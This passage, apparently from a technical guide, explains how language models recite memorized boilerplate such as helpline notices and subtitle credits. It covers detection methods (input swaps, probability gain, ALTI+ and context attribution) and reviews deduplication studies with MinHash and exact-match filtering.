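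The 800 documents make memorization more likely, but a model can fail to memorize a text with 800 copies, which is why the predictability check uses the model's own probabilities. SimpleTrace would display ten of the documents, but there would be no reason to call any one of them the source. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an output. To show that these documents caused the error, a developer would have to retrain the model without them and their near-duplicates. Retraining would still not explain why an article about a canal lock triggered the notice.

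### When the training data is secret

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders usually search a large public collection of web pages instead, like the snapshot Aerni and colleagues used for chat models. If a passage from a model's output occurs there on hundreds of unrelated sites, it is probably boilerplate and was probably in the model's training data. The input, predictability and task checks work as before, although many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities that the predictability check needs.

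Failing to find a passage is much weaker evidence than finding one. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues searched two open web collections, totaling more than 8 trillion tokens, for the 50 longest passages the models had reproduced from each book. About 61% of the passages were in neither collection, as were about 90% of those longer than 150 words. When the search ignored capitals and punctuation, only about 13% of the longest passages were missing, so most of the apparent absences were due to small differences in formatting. For the rest, the researchers suspect that the models trained on complete pirated copies, because 80 of the 81 books are in at least one of two well-known pirate collections.

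Developers can run these searches on their own data, and Google evidently runs something similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty reply with the stop reason "RECITATION" and the title of the book it had been about to quote. An outsider can tell from such a flag that the output matched a text Google checks for, but an unflagged reply may still contain a memorized notice that Google doesn't check for.

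## How can recitation be detected without the training data?

Most users can't search a model's training data, but they can change the input and see whether the output changes. If the model based a passage on the input, a relevant change should alter the passage or make it much less probable, whereas a recited passage should remain. For example, if the newsletter notice that ended the canal lock summary also appears under a summary of an article about a school play, it probably didn't come from the canal article.

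### Changing the input

The four tests below require only submitting inputs and reading outputs, so they also work on commercial services. If a service samples its output at random, the tester has to run each version of an input several times, because the output can change even when the input doesn't.

| Test | Procedure | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap or blank the input | Submit an unrelated input, or none, and look for the same passage | A stock phrase that suits both inputs, such as "This article explains" | A notice that only one kind of input sets off |
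| Change one meaningful word | Replace a word that the passage should reflect | The original word is still visible elsewhere in the input | The change itself stops the recitation |
| Cut the input short | Remove the part that the passage should be based on | The missing part was easy to guess from the rest | A recitation that starts only after the full input |
| Compare many outputs | Look for the same sentence in outputs for unrelated inputs | Different inputs that mean the same thing | A passage that appears only once, or with small changes |

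When swapping the input to test for recitation, another input of the same kind usually works better than a blank one. Because a blank input is so unusual, a model may respond with text it would never add to a real summary, like the CNN photo gallery in the summary of an empty scan. A very different input can make recited text disappear. For example, academic sentences can trigger licence notices, so replacing a physics abstract with a recipe would probably remove such a notice, even though the abstract never mentioned a licence. If the notice also appears after a different physics abstract, the content of the first abstract can't explain it.

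Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran a large-scale test of six open models that answered questions from retrieved passages and cited them. When a value, usually a year, appeared in both the answer and the passages, they replaced it in the passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, but if it repeated the original, they concluded that it had answered from memory. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify repeated the original value.

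Their first attempt overstated these rates by a factor of about two because they had left the passages' titles unchanged. If a passage is titled "2016 Summer Olympics" but its text now has 2029, a model can still take the correct year from the title. Larger changes also raised the rate. Qwen2.5-7B repeated the original year in 4.6% of cases when they moved it by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A model may reject an absurd date because it conflicts with the training data, which is different from failing to read the input. In about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5-14B reported the false year, added the true one and flagged the source as likely wrong. A tester should therefore change every mention of a detail and keep the new version plausible. More capable models will probably detect such edits more often.

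A passage may have been recited even if changing a word in the input changes the output. In the translation experiments, changing the first word of a source sentence often stopped the model from reciting. Testing words at several positions reduces the risk of missing a recitation.

Raunak and Menezes tested for memorized translations by cutting the input short. Testers who don't have the training translation can instead compare the model's output for the shortened sentence with its output for the full one. This makes false alarms more likely, since the output no longer has to match anything in the training data. For example, if a source sentence lists the weekdays and the cut removes Friday, a model that still writes "Friday" may only be completing an obvious pattern. For Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, Raunak and Menezes recommend measuring the cut in characters instead of words.

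The fourth test has done poorly in its strictest form. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, ran a German–English translation system on about 1.3 million sentences it had not trained on. Professional translators then classified 3,415 translations that various detection methods had flagged as suspicious. They judged 294 to be hallucinations, 118 of which had no connection to the source. One of these translated a sentence about opening the windows and admiring the view as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

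A search for translations that the system had given to several different sources flagged 47 of the 3,415. Of these, 18 were correct, 19 had less serious errors and only 10 were hallucinations. Some of the correct ones were translations of German sentences that paraphrased each other. The search probably missed so many hallucinations because it only matched whole translations. Of 44 distinct translations unrelated to the source, only four exactly copied a training translation, but the others contained long stretches that were frequent in the training data. Searching for repeated runs of words, as Salkar and colleagues did with summaries, should therefore find more than searching for repeated sentences.

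### Comparing probabilities

A passage can become much less probable without disappearing from the output, and the tests above would miss the difference. A more sensitive test compares the passage's probability with and without the input:

gain = log p(passage | input) − log p(passage | no input)

The logarithms here are natural ones. To calculate each term, the software feeds the finished passage to the model and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Dividing the gain by the number of tokens makes passages of different lengths comparable. With invented numbers for two passages in a summary:

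| Passage | Tokens | Log-probability with the input | Log-probability without it | Gain | Gain per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about the article's content | 12 | −6 | −48 | 42 | 3.5 |
| Helpline notice | 30 | −3 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 0.05 |

On average, the article makes each token of the content sentence about 33 times as probable (e^3.5), but each token of the notice only 1.05 times as probable, so the notice is almost as probable without the article.

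This test needs a model that returns the probabilities of text the user supplies. Open models can do this, but many commercial services can't. Sampling is a rough substitute. A log-probability of −4.5 means a chance of about 1.1%, so the notice should appear about once in 90 attempts without the article. The content sentence would practically never appear.

The "no input" condition should remove the article but keep the instruction to summarize. As with a swap, averaging over several unrelated articles of the same kind is safer than using a blank. If the sentences the model wrote before the passage stay in place, they still carry information from the article, so a later content sentence can seem to depend on the article less than it does.

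### Why the first tokens matter most

The total gain is the sum of the gains of the individual tokens:

gain = Σₜ [log p(yₜ | input, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | no input, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

Both terms include the words already written. Once the notice has begun, those words predict the rest of it with or without the input, so the later tokens gain almost nothing. Suppose the notice's first token has a probability of 0.20 with the article and 0.05 without it. That token gains 1.4, and the other 29 together gain only 0.1. The average gain is therefore 0.05 per token, even though the article made the notice four times as likely to start.

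The average gain can also be the same for a misplaced notice and a passage the user asked for. Suppose someone requests a 200-token software licence. The request raises the probability of the first token from 0.0001 to 0.9 and doesn't change the probabilities of the other 199. The total gain is 9.1, but the gain per token is 0.05, the same as for the helpline notice. The gain on the first token differs, at 9.1 for the licence and 1.4 for the notice.

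It's safer to look at the first few tokens than at just the first, because a notice might begin with an ordinary word such as "For" and become recognizable only a few words later.

### Dependence is not the same as support

A low gain shows that the passage was likely whatever the input, but the passage may still be correct. Four transcripts illustrate the possible combinations:

| | Depends on the audio | Hardly depends on the audio |
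|---|---|---|
| Supported by the audio | "The museum opens at nine", which the speaker said | "Thanks for watching", which the presenter said |
| Not supported by the audio | "The train is coming up", when the sound was a car horn | "Thanks for watching", when nobody spoke |

Only the line that the model recited is misplaced boilerplate. With a test of dependence, it is easy to confuse that line with the presenter's real thanks, and the list of Whisper's stock phrases has the same problem. Checking the transcript against the recording would expose both unsupported lines, but wouldn't show that one was a transcription error and the other was recited. The tester therefore needs both checks. The helpline notice is out of place if it has a low gain and the article never mentions a helpline.

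Low dependence also shows only that the model relied on its prior, which doesn't have to come from a stored document. "Thank you" is likely after almost any audio because people say it so often. Longer passages are better evidence because a model is very unlikely to write 30 particular tokens by chance. The notice has a 1.1% chance of appearing without any input, which is hard to explain unless the model memorized the notice or the text follows an obvious pattern. But the test can't show which documents the model learned it from.

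### Measuring the source's share in translation

Researchers can also look inside the model to estimate how much the input contributed to each word, without changing the input. This approach developed in machine translation, where Voita and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to divide credit between the source and the words already written. The method starts with the score of the predicted token and works backwards, dividing each unit's credit among the units that fed into it in proportion to what they contributed. The total stays the same all the way back to the input tokens. Voita and colleagues found that models trained on more data relied more on the source.

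*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* introduced a method called ALTI+ that needs less computation. It treats a hidden state h as a sum of vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, one from each token that fed into it. The share of token j is

cⱼ = max(0, ‖h‖ − ‖h − vⱼ‖) / Σₖ max(0, ‖h‖ − ‖h − vₖ‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the sum of a vector's absolute values. Suppose h is (4, 2), made up of (3, 1) from a source token and (1, 1) from a word already written. The size of h is 6, and its distance from the two vectors is 2 and 4. The source token therefore gets 4/6 of the credit, and the earlier word gets 2/6. ALTI+ calculates such shares in every layer and combines them along all the paths through the network.

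The method stops just before the model turns its final hidden state into word probabilities, so it can't show why the model chose one word over another. The source's share was also much lower for translations from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish, so a fixed threshold would probably flag many more translations into Zulu and Xhosa, whether or not they were wrong.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested ALTI+ on the 3,415 translations that professionals had classified. They compared it with the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability per token, and with LaBSE, a separate model that scores how similar in meaning two sentences in different languages are. Precision in the table is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90% of all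 hallucinations.

| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all hallucinations | AUC, no connection to the source | Precision, no connection to the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| Source's share (ALTI+) | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| Similarity in meaning (LaBSE) | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |

ALTI+ detected translations with no connection to the source about as well as LaBSE, without needing another model. For hallucinations in general, its precision was 12.5%, only slightly better than the roughly 9% from flagging every translation. Dale and colleagues suggest that the cause is averaging over all the words in a translation. In one example from the collection, the source was a complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm, and the translation described a hotel in the centre of Stockholm near the train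 station. "Stockholm" comes from the source, and the rest looks like a template from a booking site. Measuring how much the source contributed to each word might catch this even when the average doesn't.

The model's confidence is a poor way to detect boilerplate, because it flags translations with low probabilities, and a model usually gives high probabilities to the words of a notice it has memorized. Guerreiro and colleagues found that confidence worked best among the methods that need no human translation, but their collection doesn't separate recitations from other hallucinations, so it can't show how many recitations each method would miss.

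The ALTI+ results seem to conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, who found that the source's share was slightly higher in hallucinated translations than in good ones. But Xu and colleagues deliberately damaged the source sentences and used layer-wise relevance propagation, whereas Dale and colleagues used ALTI+ on undamaged sentences. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, looked at where the model's attention goes instead of how much the source contributes. One part of their detector measures how far the attention paid to n source tokens is from an even spread:

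distance = ½ Σⱼ |aⱼ − 1/n|

If three source tokens receive 70%, 20% and 10% of the attention, the distance from an even spread is 0.37. Another part of the detector compares the attention pattern with those of good translations. The two parts together reached an AUC of 0.872. At a threshold that caught 90% of all hallucinations, the detector also flagged 47.6% of the other translations. The false alarm rate was 3.6% when detecting translations with no connection to the source, but 64.6% when detecting partly connected ones.

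Attention can be a misleading sign of hallucination, though. Some researchers had flagged translations in which the model attended heavily to the marker at the end of the source, but almost all of those translations were correct. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* attributes this attention to the model's reliance on the words already written, which is normal for words that follow from the grammar.

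The Peru translation is missing content, which none of these averages is designed to find. *HalOmi* (2023) reverses the calculation to measure how much the model used each source token. Low values for "Spanish" and "Courses" would suggest that the translation left them out.

### Attributing a language model's output to its context

For general language models, the corresponding task is context attribution, which means estimating how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output. The usual starting point is to leave out one part at a time. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), which applies this to the steps that lead up to an AI agent's action, defines the score of part i as

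sᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | C, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − (1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | C without part i, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where C is the full context and T is the number of tokens in the output. This is the gain per token from the probability test, except that it removes only one part of the input. With a long prompt, the model has to run again for every part, so researchers look for cheaper estimates. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) describes a method with a mathematical guarantee of accuracy for models that meet a certain stability condition, and reports accurate estimates on Llama 3.2 1B.

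A score is accurate here if it predicts how removing part of the prompt would change the output, so an accurate score doesn't necessarily show where the output came from. If two passages contain the same fact, removing either one changes little, even if the model relied on both. Removing a passage also changes little if the model already learned the fact in training.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller tested the second problem in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026). They fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts, then asked them questions accompanied by three passages from those texts and three from texts left out of the fine-tuning. They tested whether four attribution methods could tell the two kinds of passage apart. The best result was 52% correct, where guessing would give 50%. Yet ContextCite, one of the four, scored up to 0.97 out of 1 on other datasets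 at predicting the effects of removing parts of the prompt.

With three of the methods, scores tended to fall once the model had learned the material, as the probability test would predict, but the change was too small or too irregular to classify individual passages. The evaluation was also hard because passages were labeled by where they came from, not by whether the model had used them in its answer.

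The swapped years provide a more direct test, since they show whether a model followed the passages. Abbas and colleagues used them to compare ten attribution methods on six models:

| What the method measures | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's predictions at the disputed value, with and without the passages | 0.79 |
| The same kind of change over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| Effect of removing or isolating single passages | 0.59–0.67 |
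| Whether a passage supports the answer | 0.51 |

ContextCite, which the researchers ran on only one model, scored 0.51. Looking at a single value works better because averaging over a sentence hides the one token that matters, which is also why a notice's first tokens are important. But a user wouldn't know in advance which value to check. When they scored every number in an answer instead, the AUC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

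Abbas and colleagues argue that support checks fail because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That would be true in ordinary use, but in their test the cited passage no longer contained the remembered year. The checker should have flagged the contradiction but didn't, so the result of 0.51 partly reflects a weak checker.

A deeper problem is that the best method measures what a model has memorized, which is not always what it uses to answer. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original year without any passages in 220 cases, but it still followed the edited passage in 191 of them. Across those 220 cases, the AUC was only 0.65. This problem matters less for misplaced boilerplate. If the support check finds no helpline notice in an article, the model can't have copied the notice from it, even when the probabilities are inconclusive.

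A detector's usefulness also depends on how common the problem is. If missing a case is c times as bad as a false alarm, flagging an output is worthwhile only when the chance that the flag is right exceeds 1/(1 + c). If the two errors are equally bad, the chance must exceed 50%, and no threshold in the study did better than 45%. If a miss is three times as bad, the chance need only exceed 25%. A long notice should be easier to detect than a year because it offers more evidence, but neither Trinh and colleagues nor Abbas and colleagues tested long notices.

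Hidden states might reveal more than output probabilities. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal states, to tell whether an answer came from memory or from the context. When they paired facts that the model knew with irrelevant passages, the probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory. When both memory and the context were sufficient, it attributed 87.1% to the context. This share is close to the 191 of 220 cases (87%) in which Qwen2.5-7B followed an edited passage despite knowing the original year. The agreement is encouraging, but there is no independent way to check the probe's attribution when both sources give the same answer. Probing also requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services rarely provide.

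## How much does deduplication help?

Repetition greatly increases memorization, so the obvious remedy is to remove duplicates before training. In the most favourable experiments, this cut the amount of training text that models recited by a factor of 6 to 20. It helped much less with the most duplicated passages, which include a lot of boilerplate. In a test on Pythia models, deduplication had almost no benefit.

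### Two standard methods

Lee and colleagues built a tool for each of the two standard methods. The first removes exact duplicate strings. It joins all the documents into one long sequence, sorts it into a suffix array (the kind of index that infini-gram searches) and finds neighbouring entries that share at least 50 tokens. When two documents share such a string, the tool deletes it from one and keeps the rest of that document.

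The second method removes whole documents that are near-duplicates of others. It lists every run of five consecutive words in each document and measures how much two lists overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of sequences that occur in both divided by the number that occur in either. It is 0 for documents that share no sequences and 1 for documents with identical sets of sequences.

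Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, because even 3 million documents form 4.5 trillion pairs. *FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparing all the pairs in a collection of that size took five days. A standard pipeline based on a shortcut called MinHash took two hours and found 92% of the near-duplicates.

MinHash uses hash functions to turn each five-word sequence into a number that is effectively random but always the same for the same sequence. For each hash function, the software keeps only the smallest number in each document. Every sequence in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the numbers kept for the two documents match only if that sequence occurs in both. The probability of a match is exactly J, so two documents with an overlap of 0.8 will match on about 80 out of 100 hash functions.

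The software then divides these numbers into groups and treats two documents as a possible match only if they agree on every number in at least one group. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 numbers per document, in 450 groups of 20. For a pair with overlap s, the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

where s²⁰ is the chance that the documents agree on one whole group. This formula gives a sharp cutoff, since the chance is about 30% for an overlap of 0.7 and more than 99% for 0.8. A possible match counts as a duplicate only if its edit similarity is also above 0.8.

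### Notices that slip through

Suppose two 100-word notices come from the same template and differ in five evenly spaced words. Each notice contains 96 five-word sequences. Each changed word alters five of them, so the notices share 96 − 25 = 71 sequences. Together they contain 96 + 96 − 71 = 121 different sequences, so the overlap is 71/121, or about 0.59.

The exact method misses this pair because the longest passage the notices share is 16 words, or roughly 20 to 30 tokens. MinHash almost certainly misses it too. The chance that the notices agree on any one whole group is about 0.00002, so even with 450 groups, the chance of a match is only about 1%. Their edit similarity of 0.95 would easily pass the final check, but a pair reaches that check only if it matches on at least one group.

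| Evenly spaced words changed | Five-word sequences in common | Overlap | Longest run in common | Chance that MinHash matches the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 0.90 | 50 words | almost 100% |
| 2 | 86 | 0.81 | 33 words | 99.9% |
| 3 | 81 | 0.73 | 25 words | 56% |
| 4 | 76 | 0.66 | 20 words | 9% |
| 5 | 71 | 0.59 | 16 words | 1% |

The position of the changes matters as much as their number. If the five changed words were next to each other in the middle of the notice, they would alter only nine sequences. The overlap would be 0.83, and both methods would catch the pair. Templates with slots scattered through the text are therefore the hardest to remove.

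The 1% is the chance that MinHash matches a single pair, and a large family of notices contains many pairs. Among 1,000 notices from this template, each would match about ten others on average. The matches would be spread unevenly, so some notices would match none, but MinHash would probably remove more than half of the family.

MinHash is poor at finding boilerplate inside longer documents. If two otherwise unrelated pages of 1,000 words each end with the same 100-word notice, their overlap is only about 0.05, so MinHash has practically no chance of matching them. The exact method would find the notice easily. But both methods would miss a subtitle credit of five or six words, because it is too short for the exact method and too small a part of the document for MinHash.

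### How much duplication Lee and colleagues found

Lee and colleagues applied both methods to four English datasets: C4, the news collection RealNews, Wikipedia, and LM1B, which consists of single sentences from news commentary.

| Dataset | Documents with a near-duplicate | Tokens in a repeated string of at least 50 tokens | Test documents with a near-duplicate in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
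| C4 | 3.0% | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| RealNews | 13.6% | 19.4% | 14.4% |
| LM1B | 4.9% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| Wikipedia | 0.4% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

LM1B has few long repeated strings because 90% of its entries are shorter than 50 tokens. In RealNews, many near-duplicates are agency stories that several sites published with slightly different formatting. In C4 and Wikipedia, much of the duplicated text is machine-generated and differs only in names, places or dates.

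Most groups of near-duplicates in C4 contain two documents, but 280 groups contain more than 5,000 each, and the largest contains 250,933. MinHash and exact string matching also find much of the same material. In C4, 77% of the documents that MinHash removes contain an exact repeated string of at least 50 tokens.

Repeated paragraphs had already been removed from C4, but the sentence about wedding decorations survived, presumably because the paragraphs containing it had different text around it. The sentence also occurs 61 times in the part of C4 set aside for testing, so a model that memorizes it gets a better test score.

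### The effect on recitation

Lee and colleagues measured the effect on recitation by training three models with 1.5 billion parameters each: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents and one on C4 without repeated strings. Each model then generated 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens that belonged to a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

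| Training data | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Without near-duplicate documents | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Without repeated strings | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication reduced recitation by a factor of 6 to 14. Deleting repeated strings worked better than deleting whole documents, perhaps because it also removes notices from pages that are otherwise unique.

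Kandpal and colleagues tested two of the same models, the original and the one trained without repeated strings. They generated a million texts from each and counted how many different 400-character sequences from the training data appeared. The original model produced 1,427,212 of them and the deduplicated model 68,090, about a twentieth as many. This count is larger partly because the researchers generated more text, but it also measures variety. A model that writes the same notice a thousand times raises the share of recited tokens each time but adds to the count of different sequences only the first time. Deduplication therefore reduced the variety of recited text as well as the amount.

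Lee and colleagues also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of documents from C4. When a document had duplicates in the training data, the original model closely copied the real continuation more than 40% of the time. The deduplicated models did so less often, but still more often than for unique documents. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that removing memorization entirely may require stricter deduplication.

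### The effect on quality

Deleting up to a fifth of the training data did not make the models worse in these experiments. Lee and colleagues measured quality by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the model's average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

On test documents with no duplicates, all the models had similar perplexity. The models trained on deduplicated data did worse only on test documents that had a near-duplicate in the original training data, because the original model had already trained on nearly the same text. Deleting repeated strings from C4 lowered the large model's perplexity on Wikipedia by almost 3 points. Repeated training runs of smaller models on the same data differed by only about 1 point, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement.

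A model can score much better on test documents that have near-duplicates in its training data. Transformer-XL, trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 10.1 on test sentences with a near-duplicate in the training data and 23.6 on the others. Without deduplication, a developer may therefore mistake memorization for better language skills.

Lee and colleagues mention two possible harms of deduplication but did not study them. Deduplication could reduce the memorization a model needs to answer factual questions from memory or quote well-known text. It could also remove attributions, which tend to repeat across documents. The software might delete only the line that names a text's source and leave the text itself, so a model could learn the content without learning whose it is.

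### Why heavily repeated text survives

Carlini and colleagues gave the three C4 models the openings of passages that occurred many times in the original data. For passages with fewer than 35 copies, the model trained without repeated strings completed 1.2% and the original model completed 3.6%. Deduplication helped for passages with up to about 100 copies, but not for those with more. Passages with at least 408 copies were significantly more likely to be extractable than those with fewer, even from models trained on deduplicated data.

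Carlini and colleagues suggest that no deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text can find every duplicate. A passage with hundreds of exact copies, like the notice in the example, usually has many altered versions too, and the software may delete the exact copies but leave versions with scattered changes. Near-duplicates contribute a large part of the memorization that exact copies do, so the remaining versions could be enough for the model to memorize the wording they share.

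The two tests measure different things, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the large fall in unprompted recitation. Carlini and colleagues supplied the true opening of each passage, which makes recitation much easier, whereas the other experiments measured how often a model recites anything at all. Deduplication could make a model far less likely to start a notice without removing its ability to finish one. The unprompted test is closer to what happens with misplaced boilerplate, since the input rarely contains the notice's opening. But it averages over all kinds of text, so it can't show how much deduplication reduces recitation of the most common notices.

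Carlini and colleagues also tested the OPT models, which were trained on deduplicated data. The OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the GPT-Neo model with 125 million. But OPT's training data only partly overlaps with the Pile, so deduplication may not be the main reason for the difference.

### Almost no benefit for Pythia

The Pythia models offer a more direct comparison, since their developers trained each size twice, once on the original Pile and once on a deduplicated version. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) prompted the models with random five-token fragments of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each model, and searched the output for passages of at least 50 tokens from the training data. It then used the rate at which new passages appeared to estimate how many different ones each model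 could produce in total.

| Model | Share of output tokens recited | Estimated number of different 50-token passages |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, original data | 0.453% | 4,366,732 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated data | 0.578% | 4,147,688 |
| Pythia 6.9B, original data | 0.548% | 6,762,021 |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated data | 0.596% | 6,761,831 |

Deduplication lowered the estimated total by 5% for the smaller model and hardly at all for the larger one. The share of recited output rose by 28% for the smaller model and 9% for the larger one. The paper attributes the small effect on the total to coarse deduplication but doesn't explain the rise. Deduplication may have caused it by shrinking the dataset, since a model that trains for the same number of steps then sees each remaining text more often.

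The estimates are lower bounds, and the paper shows that they can be far too low, so a 5% difference means little. But they do rule out a reduction close to the tenfold one on C4. This suggests that how much deduplication helps depends heavily on how thorough it is.

The deduplicated Pile still contains repeated passages that models trained on it recite. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* sampled 32 such passages for each deduplicated Pythia model it studied. The model could reproduce each passage, and the passage's last 32 tokens occurred more than five times in the deduplicated data. Those endings are shorter than the 50-token minimum that Lee and colleagues used, so their exact-match method could have left such passages in place too.

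### Text that occurs only once

Deduplication removes only repeated text, so it would leave in place most of the rare texts that scored highest for counterfactual memorization in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. This limitation matters more for private information than for boilerplate.

Kandpal and colleagues tested three ways of telling recited sequences from newly written ones. Deduplication lowered the AUC of two methods, from 0.76 to 0.67 and from 0.86 to 0.68. The AUC of the third, which compares the model's perplexity on a text with that of another model, fell only from 0.88 to 0.87. Kandpal and colleagues suspect that the few texts a deduplicated model still recites are distinctive, which would make them easier to recognize.

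### Why some collections are only partly deduplicated

People who build training datasets often deduplicate each source or web crawl separately. A page found in 12 crawls could therefore remain in the dataset 12 times.

In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 34 European languages, then gave it the first half of each of 965 training documents and compared its continuations with the second halves. The similarity was high in 51 cases, but most of these documents were translations or code, where some overlap is normal.

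The rest included English and French documents from FineWeb, a large web collection that nobody had deduplicated as a whole. For these, the model reproduced boilerplate, such as page headers, word for word, then wrote about a different topic from the original. Bergmanis and colleagues attribute this to the incomplete deduplication. That is plausible, but they inspected only a few documents and had no model trained on fully deduplicated data for comparison.

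An Estonian medical leaflet from the same test occurred three times in the Estonian data, even though the team had run its duplicate filter over that whole dataset. It occurred twice more in the translation data, and the model had also trained on versions of it in other languages.

That filter would have caught the pair of notices that MinHash misses. It removes any paragraph in which more than half of the five-word sequences have appeared earlier in the data. In the second notice, 71 of 96 sequences (74%) would have appeared in the first. The filter would also catch a notice at the foot of an otherwise unique page, as long as the notice is a separate paragraph. But the English dataset was too large for the team to run the filter on, and they ran it on each French and German source separately.

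The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Bore and colleagues explain that a builder who adds new documents to a collection has to check each one against everything already there. In their tests, the standard pipeline slowed down sharply as the collection grew. Their system links similar documents in a graph and compares a new document only with its nearest neighbours. With 30 million documents, still a small collection by current standards, it was up to eight times as fast as the standard pipeline and found 94–97% of the near-duplicates that pipeline found.

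### What builders do in 2026

Some developers now deduplicate across an entire collection. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training data for the company's first open-weight model. Removing exact copies reduced the initial 245 billion web pages to 97 billion. The company then used MinHash to find possible near-duplicates and checked the edit distance for most of them, as Lee and colleagues had done. Removing near-duplicates cut the main web data from 111 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion. The company did this both within each source and across the whole mixture, accepting that it would lose some documents that were not duplicates.

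Reflection AI then deliberately repeated some of the remaining text. The final mixture contained 13.7 trillion unique tokens, but the model trained on 23.8 trillion, so each token appeared 1.7 times on average. For English web pages, the company discarded the lower-quality tiers and repeated the best pages about twice.

Deliberately repeating the data doesn't undo the deduplication. Showing a page twice doubles its exposure, whereas the wedding sentence had 61,036 times the exposure of a unique one. But extra passes through the data do make recitation more common.

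Templates remain difficult even for these pipelines. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found large groups of pages that MinHash had missed in *CuraWeb*, a web collection from the Chinese company Meituan. Typical examples were tax calculators for different places, which had the same structure but different numbers. Some groups contained hundreds of thousands of pages, and in the worst of these, 99.96% of the pages were duplicates.

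Li and colleagues therefore added a step that compares meaning. A separate model turns each page into a list of numbers, and pages with similar lists count as possible duplicates. Because one close match is often misleading, the software requires at least two matches before it removes a page. It gives each match 2 to 8 points, with more for closer matches, and removes the page only if the total passes 10.

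| Stage | Documents remaining |
|---|---|
| Web pages collected from 2013 to 2024 | 184.9 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 41.4 billion |
| After filtering for language, safety and quality | 23.3 billion |
| After MinHash | 8.0 billion |
| After comparing meaning | 6.4 billion |

The last step is still imprecise. Even among the closest matches, GPT-4o classified 28% of the pairs it treated as duplicates as non-duplicates, compared with 37.5% without the points system. The step may also remove useful facts, such as the numbers that distinguish one tax page from another, which are what readers visit the page to find.

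When Li and colleagues left out the comparison of meaning, their models scored lower on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. A step that targets templates should reduce recitation, but Li's team did not measure recitation, so their results can't show by how much.

### Does it prevent misplaced boilerplate?

The experiments on deduplicated data measured what models write when given no prompt, a short fragment, or the opening of a training document. They did not measure how often misplaced notices appear when a model summarizes an article or translates a sentence, so any benefit for those tasks is inferred from the general fall in recitation.

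The inference is reasonable for summarization, since the model that Keleg and colleagues trained on cleaned reference summaries stopped repeating itself. However, they checked only the summaries for repeats. Deduplicating the articles would not have had the same effect, because thousands of different articles can have the same stock sentence as their summary.

The same problem arises in translation. When Raunak and colleagues paired 21 sentences with 1,000 unrelated ones each, no pair occurred twice, so software that removes repeated pairs would have kept all 21,000. To find these pairs, a developer would have to search the translations separately from their sources, as the researchers' detector did.

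Such a search can flag correct translations, since a short one such as "Thank you" can fit many sources. A long sentence that appears with hundreds of unrelated sources is much more suspicious. For speech recognition, the search would have to look for repeated lines instead of repeated transcripts, because a subtitle credit is only a small part of each file. Deleting every copy of the line would also remove it from videos in which someone reads it aloud, so a developer would need to check the audio to decide which copies to delete.

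## What else reduces recitation?

Deduplication leaves many short lines and templates in the training data. Developers can also delete repeated lines directly or change how the model learns from them. After training, anyone who runs the model can restrict its output, and users can change their requests. Researchers have tested most of these methods on copied books and articles, or on unsupported details in general, so we usually have to infer their effect on misplaced boilerplate.

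### Deleting lines

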